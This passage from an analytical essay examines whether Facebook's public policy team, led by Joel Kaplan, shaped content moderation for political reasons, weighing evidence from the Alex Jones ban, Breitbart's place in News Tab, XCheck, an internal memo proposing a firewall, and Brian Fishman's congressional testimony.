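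The case of Alex Jones, a conspiracy theorist who ran the website Infowars, involved a different set of rules, under which Facebook bans some people and organisations for what they have done on or off the platform. In May 2019 it banned Jones, the right-wing commentator Milo Yiannopoulos and Louis Farrakhan, the leader of the Nation of Islam (Wagner, 2019, *Facebook Bans High-Profile Figures Alex Jones, Yiannopoulos and Farrakhan*). Under the same policy, Facebook also removed other users' praise of the most dangerous groups, such as ISIS and the Ku Klux Klan. Brian Fishman, who ran the policy, called it "incredibly blunt" in the January 6th Committee's *Interview of Brian Fishman* (2022).

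Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg personally intervened to soften Alex Jones' Facebook ban* (2021) summarised a BuzzFeed report in which sources said that staff had intended the ban on Jones to cover posts supporting him, but Zuckerberg vetoed that part. Stone told BuzzFeed that many teams contributed to Facebook's big decisions and that it was absurd to suggest otherwise. Zuckerberg could have had a reason unrelated to party politics, because the wider ban would have punished ordinary users for approving of Jones. BuzzFeed's sources attributed the veto to him and not to Kaplan, so the case is better evidence of how Zuckerberg used his power than of the policy team's influence.

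### Breitbart, News Tab and the alleged whitelist

Facebook introduced News Tab, a separate section for journalism, in 2019. The main tier contained curated stories from publishers Facebook paid, such as the Journal, the Times and the Post. Breitbart was in a second tier, which matched news to each user's interests. Facebook did not pay publishers in that tier, according to the Journal.

After the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, an employee posted screenshots of Breitbart headlines about riots and looting, argued that the site was trying to portray Black Americans very negatively, and wrote, "Get Breitbart out of News Tab." A researcher answered that this would be "a very difficult policy discussion" at best, according to CBN's *'Restrain Right-Wing Publishers'*, which quotes the Journal's October 2021 article on these exchanges.

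A senior researcher objected that Facebook could not remove Breitbart for how it framed the news, because Facebook did not judge publishers' journalistic integrity that way. He wrote that it could remove publishers whose trust and quality scores were falling, which might well include Breitbart. But trust in CNN had fallen two years earlier, and he asked whether Facebook would treat CNN the same way.

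He was right that a standard invented for one publisher would be hard to defend. His comparison with CNN is weaker. It concerned falling scores, while other employees objected that Breitbart's scores were very low to begin with, as Engadget's *Facebook documents show inner turmoil over approach to conservative content* recounts. Facebook could have set a minimum score for every publisher, and CNN's earlier decline would then have mattered only if it had taken CNN below the minimum.

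Facebook said that Breitbart met its requirements for News Tab, which barred publishers that repeatedly shared misinformation. Employees questioned Zuckerberg about this in the summer of 2020, after Breitbart had promoted unfounded coronavirus treatments. He replied that the site had one strike in the past 90 days and would need two to be removed, according to The Week's *Facebook employees report 'pattern of preferential treatment' for conservatives who spread misinformation*. But the company had recently cleared strikes against Breitbart. If any of the cleared strikes fell within the same 90 days, the site kept its place partly because of an escalation. The published accounts do not include the dates needed to confirm this.

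In October 2021 a former member of the integrity staff alleged that the public policy team had defended a "white list" exempting Breitbart and other chosen publishers from the rules against false news. The allegation was in an affidavit to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which the Washington Post reported. When someone questioned the arrangement in a meeting, Kaplan allegedly asked whether they wanted to start a fight with Steve Bannon, Breitbart's chairman. Kaplan told the Post that no such list had ever existed and that he had always pushed for fair treatment of publishers, whatever their politics.

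The removal of strikes does not refute Kaplan's denial, since Facebook could have spared Breitbart case by case without keeping a list. Zuckerberg's answer about the single strike suggests that the company was at least counting Breitbart's strikes in 2020. But the alleged exchange probably happened before Bannon left Breitbart in January 2018, so the 2020 records cannot show whether it took place, and the allegation rests on one person's sworn account.

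The Journal revealed in September 2021 that Facebook kept lists of accounts for special treatment under a programme called XCheck, or cross-check. XCheck covered at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020, including those of celebrities, politicians and journalists. It exempted some from the Community Standards entirely and delayed action against others until employees had reviewed their posts. Listed accounts received this protection automatically, whereas in an escalation an employee had to ask for a review of a particular fact-check or penalty. Facebook told the Journal that criticism of XCheck was fair and that it was working to fix the programme. Because the lists included so many kinds of prominent people, XCheck is better evidence that Facebook favoured the powerful than that it favoured conservatives.

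### Whether the cases show favouritism

Conservatives' two-thirds share of the escalations in NBC's count is weak evidence of favouritism by itself. Suppose fact-checkers' ratings led to 300 strikes, 200 of them against conservative pages. If employees escalated a tenth of the strikes on each side, conservatives would account for 20 of the 30 escalations even though staff had treated both sides alike. Facebook had also promised to hire more people to work with right-of-centre organisations after Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, reviewed conservative complaints in 2019. Those employees may have filed more requests because supporting conservative partners was their job.

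Later research has made it more plausible that conservative pages would earn more strikes under a neutral rule. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Twitter later suspended the pro-Trump users 4.4 times as often as the pro-Biden users. But the pro-Trump users had shared far more links to low-quality news sites and were more likely to be bots. The researchers found similar differences in news sharing in other data from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

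The magazine Reason objected that the result depends on who decides what counts as misinformation. Mosleh and colleagues had tested this by using ratings of the news sites from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and then from Republicans alone, and the difference remained. This is strong evidence against the claim that liberal fact-checkers created the whole gap, but it does not show that Twitter's suspensions were fair. The researchers could not see why Twitter had suspended each account, and a site's general quality does not determine whether a particular post is true.

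Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied the question using Community Notes instead of professional fact-checkers. Community Notes is a feature of X (formerly Twitter) that shows a note on a post only if users with different viewpoints find it helpful. These users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the site. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) adds that low-quality outlets are mostly on the right, so if people on both sides share news that suits their politics, those on the right will spread more misinformation. That result relies on scores from one company, NewsGuard, so it is more exposed to Reason's objection.

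These studies weaken the conservative complaint that unequal penalties prove bias, as well as the argument that the number of escalations shows favouritism. But they do not explain why Facebook removed strikes after fact-checkers had issued their ratings. Testing those decisions for favouritism would require comparing how often Facebook cleared strikes for conservative publishers and for others with similar records. NBC reported that CNN, CBS and Yahoo had escalations, but the available accounts of its report do not include the outcomes.

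Without that comparison, the best evidence is what employees wrote at the time. In the Diamond and Silk and PragerU cases, they cited a partner's sensitivity as a reason for review, and according to the memo, some of the public policy team's requests explicitly mentioned fear of political consequences. This is good evidence that expected complaints from conservatives helped some publishers avoid penalties. It does not show that Kaplan or his staff favored conservative publishers for their own sake, since a company afraid of whoever could hurt it most might have acted the same way.

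In 2019 Facebook's data scientists studied two ranking tools, the weakened version of Sparing Sharing and Informed Engagement, which reduced the reach of posts that people tended to share without reading. They estimated that removing both would increase Breitbart's traffic by 20%, the Washington Times's by 18% and the Epoch Times's by 11%, according to Journal figures cited in Legal Insurrection's *Internal Facebook Documents Reveal Suppression of Conservative Sites*. The researchers did not think Facebook had intended this effect, but one warned of a backlash if conservatives learned of it. The estimates suggest that Facebook did not have a general policy of favouring right-wing publishers, but they do not rule out favours in individual cases.

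The internal documents the Journal reviewed for its October 2021 article contained no equivalent debates about left-leaning publishers. Power Line's *Facebook's political maelstrom exposed* (2021) took this as a sign of bias among staff, who apparently never asked whether the Times or the Post should lose reach for false reporting. That is possible, but employees may also have written more about the right because they found more violations there, or because they believed only right-wing publishers were escaping punishment. The Journal noted that its documents did not capture all employee messages, so other debates may have taken place. Even a complete record of these debates would not show how Facebook treated left-leaning pages with two strikes, because staff could have enforced or waived penalties without discussing them on a message board.

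## The integrity staff's complaint, the proposed separation and the company's answer

In December 2020 the departing Facebook data scientist argued in his memo, *Political Influences on Content Policy*, that the disputes over ranking and strikes stemmed from how the company was organised. He wrote that political considerations routinely influenced content decisions. Facebook asked the public policy and communications teams for input when it enforced rules, drafted new ones or designed algorithms, and those teams often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors. Integrity staff commonly complained about this, and some of their directors had openly said the company should exclude the public policy team from the process. He thought Facebook could and should put a firewall between content policy and other parts of the company.

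He had good evidence that the team intervened, including the written objection that stopped the July 2020 changes to group recommendations. His argument about senior executives was weaker. They, and sometimes Zuckerberg, made the final decision on whether prominent posts, including several of Trump's, broke the rules. He argued that it was unclear why anyone needed to consult them if they were only applying a written policy, and he suspected political reasons. But written rules leave some posts in doubt, and a company might reasonably want its leaders to answer for a decision about a president's speech.

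The memo also lists the ways Facebook kept discretion over fact-checking, which the company described as independent. Staff could classify a post as opinion, which exempted it from checking. They could also apply the exemptions for politicians and newsworthy posts, decline to treat a page as a repeat offender, or make a one-off exception, as they did for Live Action. The data scientist did not blame the people who wrote and applied the rules, and called the company's moderation system "a massive achievement".

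### How the firewall would have worked

He wanted staff to decide cases under existing rules without involving the public policy team, the communications team or anyone else whose job was to deal with outsiders. Lobbyists would still manage relationships with politicians and explain the company's decisions to them, but would not make those decisions. He said Facebook already enforced its advertising rules this way. When the company wrote new rules or changed its algorithms, the public policy team could contribute more.

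Defenders of the existing arrangement said the company needed the team's knowledge. An internal explanation quoted in the memo mentions translation, social and political context, and the regulatory risks of different penalties. The data scientist thought other staff could handle translation and context, and an independent team could advise on complying with the law. He pointed out that technology companies had managed to obey laws such as SESTA, an American statute against online sex trafficking, and Europe's "right to be forgotten". But "regulatory risks" can also mean the risk of angering lawmakers. No independent legal team could replace a lobbyist's judgement about that risk, which was also the consideration the data scientist most wanted to keep out of enforcement.

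He also worried about bargaining. The public policy team negotiated with governments, which knew how much Facebook affected political debate, and he imagined that politicians routinely asked for special treatment. Under the existing structure, the people who received these requests could help grant them. He was guessing, though senators had made this kind of request when they complained before Facebook exempted Live Action's video.

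Facebook had recently set up the Oversight Board, an outside body that could make binding decisions about individual posts. The data scientist did not think the board would have had the authority to change most of the cases in his memo, because they involved ranking, repeat-offender status, the opinion exemption or the list of dangerous individuals. He preferred the model of a news organisation that separates its editors from its business side. He admitted this separation was imperfect but thought it far stronger than anything Facebook had.

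### Statements from other staff

The memo quotes several people who had reached similar conclusions, including Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer. He wrote on Twitter in May 2020 that one policy organisation was responsible for both the platform's rules and "keeping governments happy". He thought it very hard for people to make decisions on principle when the company also judged them on whether politicians regulated or investigated it. He wanted different vice-presidents to represent the two interests, and hoped the one arguing from principle would win "more than their share" of disputes.

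In June the engineering lead for Civic Integrity wrote that Facebook was forcing its policy staff to "simultaneously optimize for two goals": making clear and consistent choices about speech, and planning for how governments would react to those choices. Another colleague, unnamed in the published copy, had heard from many members of the content policy team that they felt pressure to align their recommendations with policymakers' interests. This account is second-hand, but it is particularly useful because it concerns the people who wrote the rules. They had less reason to blame the reviewers than engineers whose proposals had failed.

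A researcher who quit in 2020 wrote that decision-makers had "prematurely stifled or severely constrained" promising safeguards, often because they feared "public and policy stakeholder responses". The researcher had also seen Facebook roll back safeguards that already worked. The memo lists this note under October, but *Joel Kaplan's Policy Team Sways Big Facebook Decisions Like Alex Jones Ban* quotes BuzzFeed's report that the researcher quit in August. The Toronto Star's *When Facebook faced its own insurrection* (2021) took "stakeholders" to mean Trump's allies and investors. That may be right, but the word could equally cover regulators or Democrats in Congress.

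The Irish Times' *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules* describes another internal note that asked for a firewall to keep political and media pressure from determining which posts stayed up. According to Nieman Lab, an employee wrote on the day of the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 that leaders had overridden "research based policy decisions" to serve groups like those inciting the violence. These statements suggest that the complaint extended well beyond one departing employee. They are weaker evidence on whether the complaint was justified, because most of them do not identify a particular decision.

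The data scientist described a less obvious effect of the approval process in a second farewell post, about a technique called de-amplification. In simplified form, the ranking software gave a post the score

γ₁ × (upstream + γ₂ × downstream),

where "upstream" is the value of the user's own engagement with the post and "downstream" is the value of what happens if the user passes it on. Suppose these are worth 10 and 20, and both multipliers are 1, so the post scores 30. An ordinary demotion that halves γ₁ reduces the score to 15. De-amplification that halves γ₂ reduces it to 20, and would have almost no effect on a post that few people were likely to share.

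He thought this was an inefficient way to reduce misinformation. He guessed that staff found it difficult to get approval for stronger demotions, so they started projects nominally about giving users what they valued and launched the ones that reduced harmful posts. A colleague replied that the software was so bad at detecting misinformation that stronger demotions were often not an option. If the guess was right, the need for approval had made the engineering worse, but Kaplan also had good reason to ask engineers what a proposal was really for.

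### The replies under the memo

One colleague complained that people on the left and the right were pushing Facebook to remove more and more speech, and that the memo did not consider freedom of expression. The colleague also thought it was contradictory to object to executives interfering while wanting the company to be more opinionated about content, and doubted that fact-checkers were free of political motives.

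The data scientist conceded that his argument was not fully coherent. He still believed that an organisation could have strong opinions without being partisan, and gave the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times, the Guardian and the Economist as examples. The comparison is limited because a reader who dislikes one newspaper's outlook can buy another, whereas Facebook ranks posts for people of all political views. A firewall also would not satisfy someone whose main concern was censorship, because an independent content policy team might remove more speech than one that answered to a lobbyist.

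Another colleague thought the data scientist was probably right about everything but feared that following his advice could "hasten our own demise". The colleague worried that governments might become more likely to ban, break up or tax the company, which would interfere with the good it did. The data scientist asked whether there was any empirical or theoretical reason to think doing the right thing was a bad strategy for survival. The colleague's fear was reasonable, since governments do have those powers. But it is hard to defend the existing structure on those grounds without accepting the memo's main claim, that political considerations affected decisions about content.

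Another suggestion in the replies was for Facebook to give the Oversight Board power over ranking changes, and perhaps let an outside authority write the content rules. This would have gone further than a firewall by taking some decisions away from Zuckerberg as well as Kaplan.

### The company's answer and the comparison with Twitter

When Politico reported on the memo in October 2021, Facebook spokesman Corey Chambliss said the public policy team was one of many groups the company consulted. He called its perspective "key to understanding local context" and said no team's opinion had more influence than another's. Joe Osborne, another spokesman, dismissed the reports about Kaplan as "warmed over conspiracy theories about the influence of one person". Both statements appear in Business Insider's *A 'lobbyist who has to make the president happy'* (2021).

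Chambliss's claim about equal influence doesn't answer the complaint, even if it is true. If every department in a launch review can block a proposal, they all have the same power, but the public policy team can still stop a change for political reasons. Osborne's reply answers an exaggerated version of the criticism. Stamos and the Civic Integrity engineer had objected to the incentives the structure created, which would have remained if someone else had held Kaplan's job.

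Business Insider reported that Google's content and public policy teams answered to different executives, as Twitter's did. The employee who compared Facebook with Twitter in a comment under the memo wrote that Facebook had "simply chosen not to do it that way". Evelyn Douek, a Harvard scholar of content moderation, told Politico that if Facebook said politics played no part in moderation, it should have an internal structure to match.

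These examples show that a large platform can operate with separate reporting lines, but not that separation made Twitter's or Google's decisions less political. Both teams would still ultimately report to the chief executive. At Facebook, Zuckerberg himself weakened Sparing Sharing after hearing from both sides. Separating the teams might have changed the advice he received, but he could still have given political reasons as much weight as he liked.

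### What Brian Fishman told Congress

In the same month as the memo, Facebook disbanded Civic Integrity, a team of about 300 people, and moved its members elsewhere in the company, Fortune (2021) reported. Brian Fishman, who ran the policy on dangerous organisations, told the House January 6th Committee in 2022 that other teams had complained that Civic Integrity did not consult them. The team had its own engineers, so it could build things without help and had less reason to collaborate. Fishman stressed that this was effectively hearsay and did not match his own experience. If the complaints were fair, some resistance to the team's proposals may have had nothing to do with politics. That would not explain the objections that explicitly mentioned political reactions.

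Fishman's own job shows how closely Facebook had joined the two functions. He wrote rules on Bickert's team, but his most formal title was director of public policy, and he sometimes accompanied lobbyists to meetings with members of Congress. He could explain the rules to legislators as an expert, which is an advantage of having the teams work together. The data scientist's plan would have kept the lobbyists out of enforcement but could still have allowed such meetings.

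Committee staff asked Fishman about Stop the Steal, a movement built on the false claim that fraud had cost Trump the 2020 election. Facebook removed the first group of that name soon after the vote. Fishman did not remember who made the decision, but answered, "Monika, Joel, probably. Maybe Nick." He said that Facebook deleted huge numbers of groups without involving anyone so senior, and that difficult cases went to more senior staff. Most of those cases were political, he said, and some of the others involved bullying, medical misinformation or child safety. He said Facebook tried to make such decisions without reference to political perspective, but he was sure that leaders had discussed how outsiders would see the Stop the Steal removal.

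In November and December 2020 Fishman argued for removing more of the Stop the Steal groups. He said the discussions would have included senior public policy staff and engineering leaders such as Rosen, but he could not remember what position each of them took. Some people were reluctant to suppress the real frustration of much of the electorate, even though misinformation had caused it. Fishman thought Facebook should have acted anyway, though he doubted that this would have prevented the attack on the Capitol, because the same claims were spreading throughout conservative media. His account reads more like a disagreement about speech and the risk of violence than a veto by lobbyists, but the gaps in his memory limit its value.

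Fishman also proposed a separation of his own, based on how governments organise intelligence. He argued that the people who assess a threat should not also recommend what to do about it, because decision-makers will wonder whether they skewed the analysis to get the result they wanted. His own team had done both jobs. He thought it had done them honestly, and that it had taken on both only because it had to. In launch review, this principle would restrict the integrity teams as well as Kaplan's. Engineers often estimated the benefits of changes they wanted to launch, and the public policy team predicted the backlash against changes it opposed. An independent group could have checked both the estimates and the predictions.

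### Partisan sympathy or deference to power

Republicans held the White House from January 2017 until after the data scientist left, and controlled both houses of Congress for the first two of those years. In Washington, a policy team that sympathised with Republicans would therefore often have given the same advice as one that deferred to whoever governed, so other countries provide a better test of which explanation is right.

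In August 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ankhi Das, Facebook's head of public policy in India, had opposed designating T. Raja Singh a dangerous individual. Singh belonged to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party, and the memo describes him as a politician who regularly posted hate speech. A Facebook spokesman acknowledged Das had raised concerns about the political fallout, but said her opposition "wasn't the sole factor" in the decision to let Singh remain. Facebook banned him the following month.

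Few of the American cases include such a direct admission from the company. Fear of the Indian government, rather than Kaplan's Republican background, explains why a colleague in India would protect a member of Modi's party. But Stamos wrote that Facebook generally drew its policy heads outside the United States from the ruling party, and rarely from disadvantaged ethnic groups, religions or castes. He named nobody. If he was right, some local heads may also have shared the politics of the governments they were trying to please.

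Documents archived at Harvard's Shorenstein Center show that employees thought Facebook was doing too little about hate speech and incitement in India, including anti-Muslim content from the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation. This suggests that the problem went beyond Singh, but it does not show that the public policy team was responsible.

Uribe said that integrity changes had the opposite political effect in other countries, so reviewers who favoured the right everywhere would have had a reason to support those changes abroad. By his account, the reviewers concentrated on the United States. This is evidence against a general preference for conservatives, but not against loyalty to the Republican Party. If Fishman was right that Kaplan probably helped decide to remove the first Stop the Steal group, the removal is evidence against simple party loyalty.

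Deference to whoever governs does not explain every case either. When Kaplan argued against removing Trump's video in December 2015, Trump held no office and Barack Obama was president. But Republicans controlled Congress, and the reported warning was about a conservative backlash. Deference to anyone who could do the company serious political damage is a better explanation. XCheck, which protected celebrities and journalists as well as politicians, suggests that Facebook's caution extended even further.

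Employees cite fear more often than sympathy in their explanations. One former employee told Politico that "making the president happy was the top priority" much of the time. Another wrote, "We're scared of political backlash if we enforce our policies without exemptions," according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook employees pushed for greater censorship of conservative publishers, documents show*. According to a 2019 internal document quoted by Gizmodo (2022), staff usually had "considerable leeway" over decisions affecting a wide range of content, but policy concerns became "significantly higher" when politics was involved.

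The Journal's October 2021 article, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Working the refs works* (2021), similarly reported that internal documents showed Facebook's leaders were so intent on avoiding accusations of bias that they regularly put politics at the centre of their decisions. The documents did not establish whether bias influenced the company's decisions overall. But a company that changes decisions to avoid complaints gives an advantage to the side that complains most effectively, whatever its executives' own politics.

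### The changes of 2025 and 2026

On 7 January 2025, just after Kaplan became chief global affairs officer, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace independent fact-checkers in the United States with a system like X's Community Notes. Kaplan said the new system would let the "community" decide when posts needed more context, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg's Immoderate Proposal* (2025). The change would also end the use in the United States of the strikes that Kaplan's team had contested.

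Trump returned to the presidency less than two weeks later. The timing does not help distinguish partisan sympathy from deference, because either could have motivated the change. Kaplan's public role is also ambiguous, because the data scientist's proposed firewall would have allowed him to explain such a decision but not to make it, and Zuckerberg announced the change himself. Bickert left the company in 2026.
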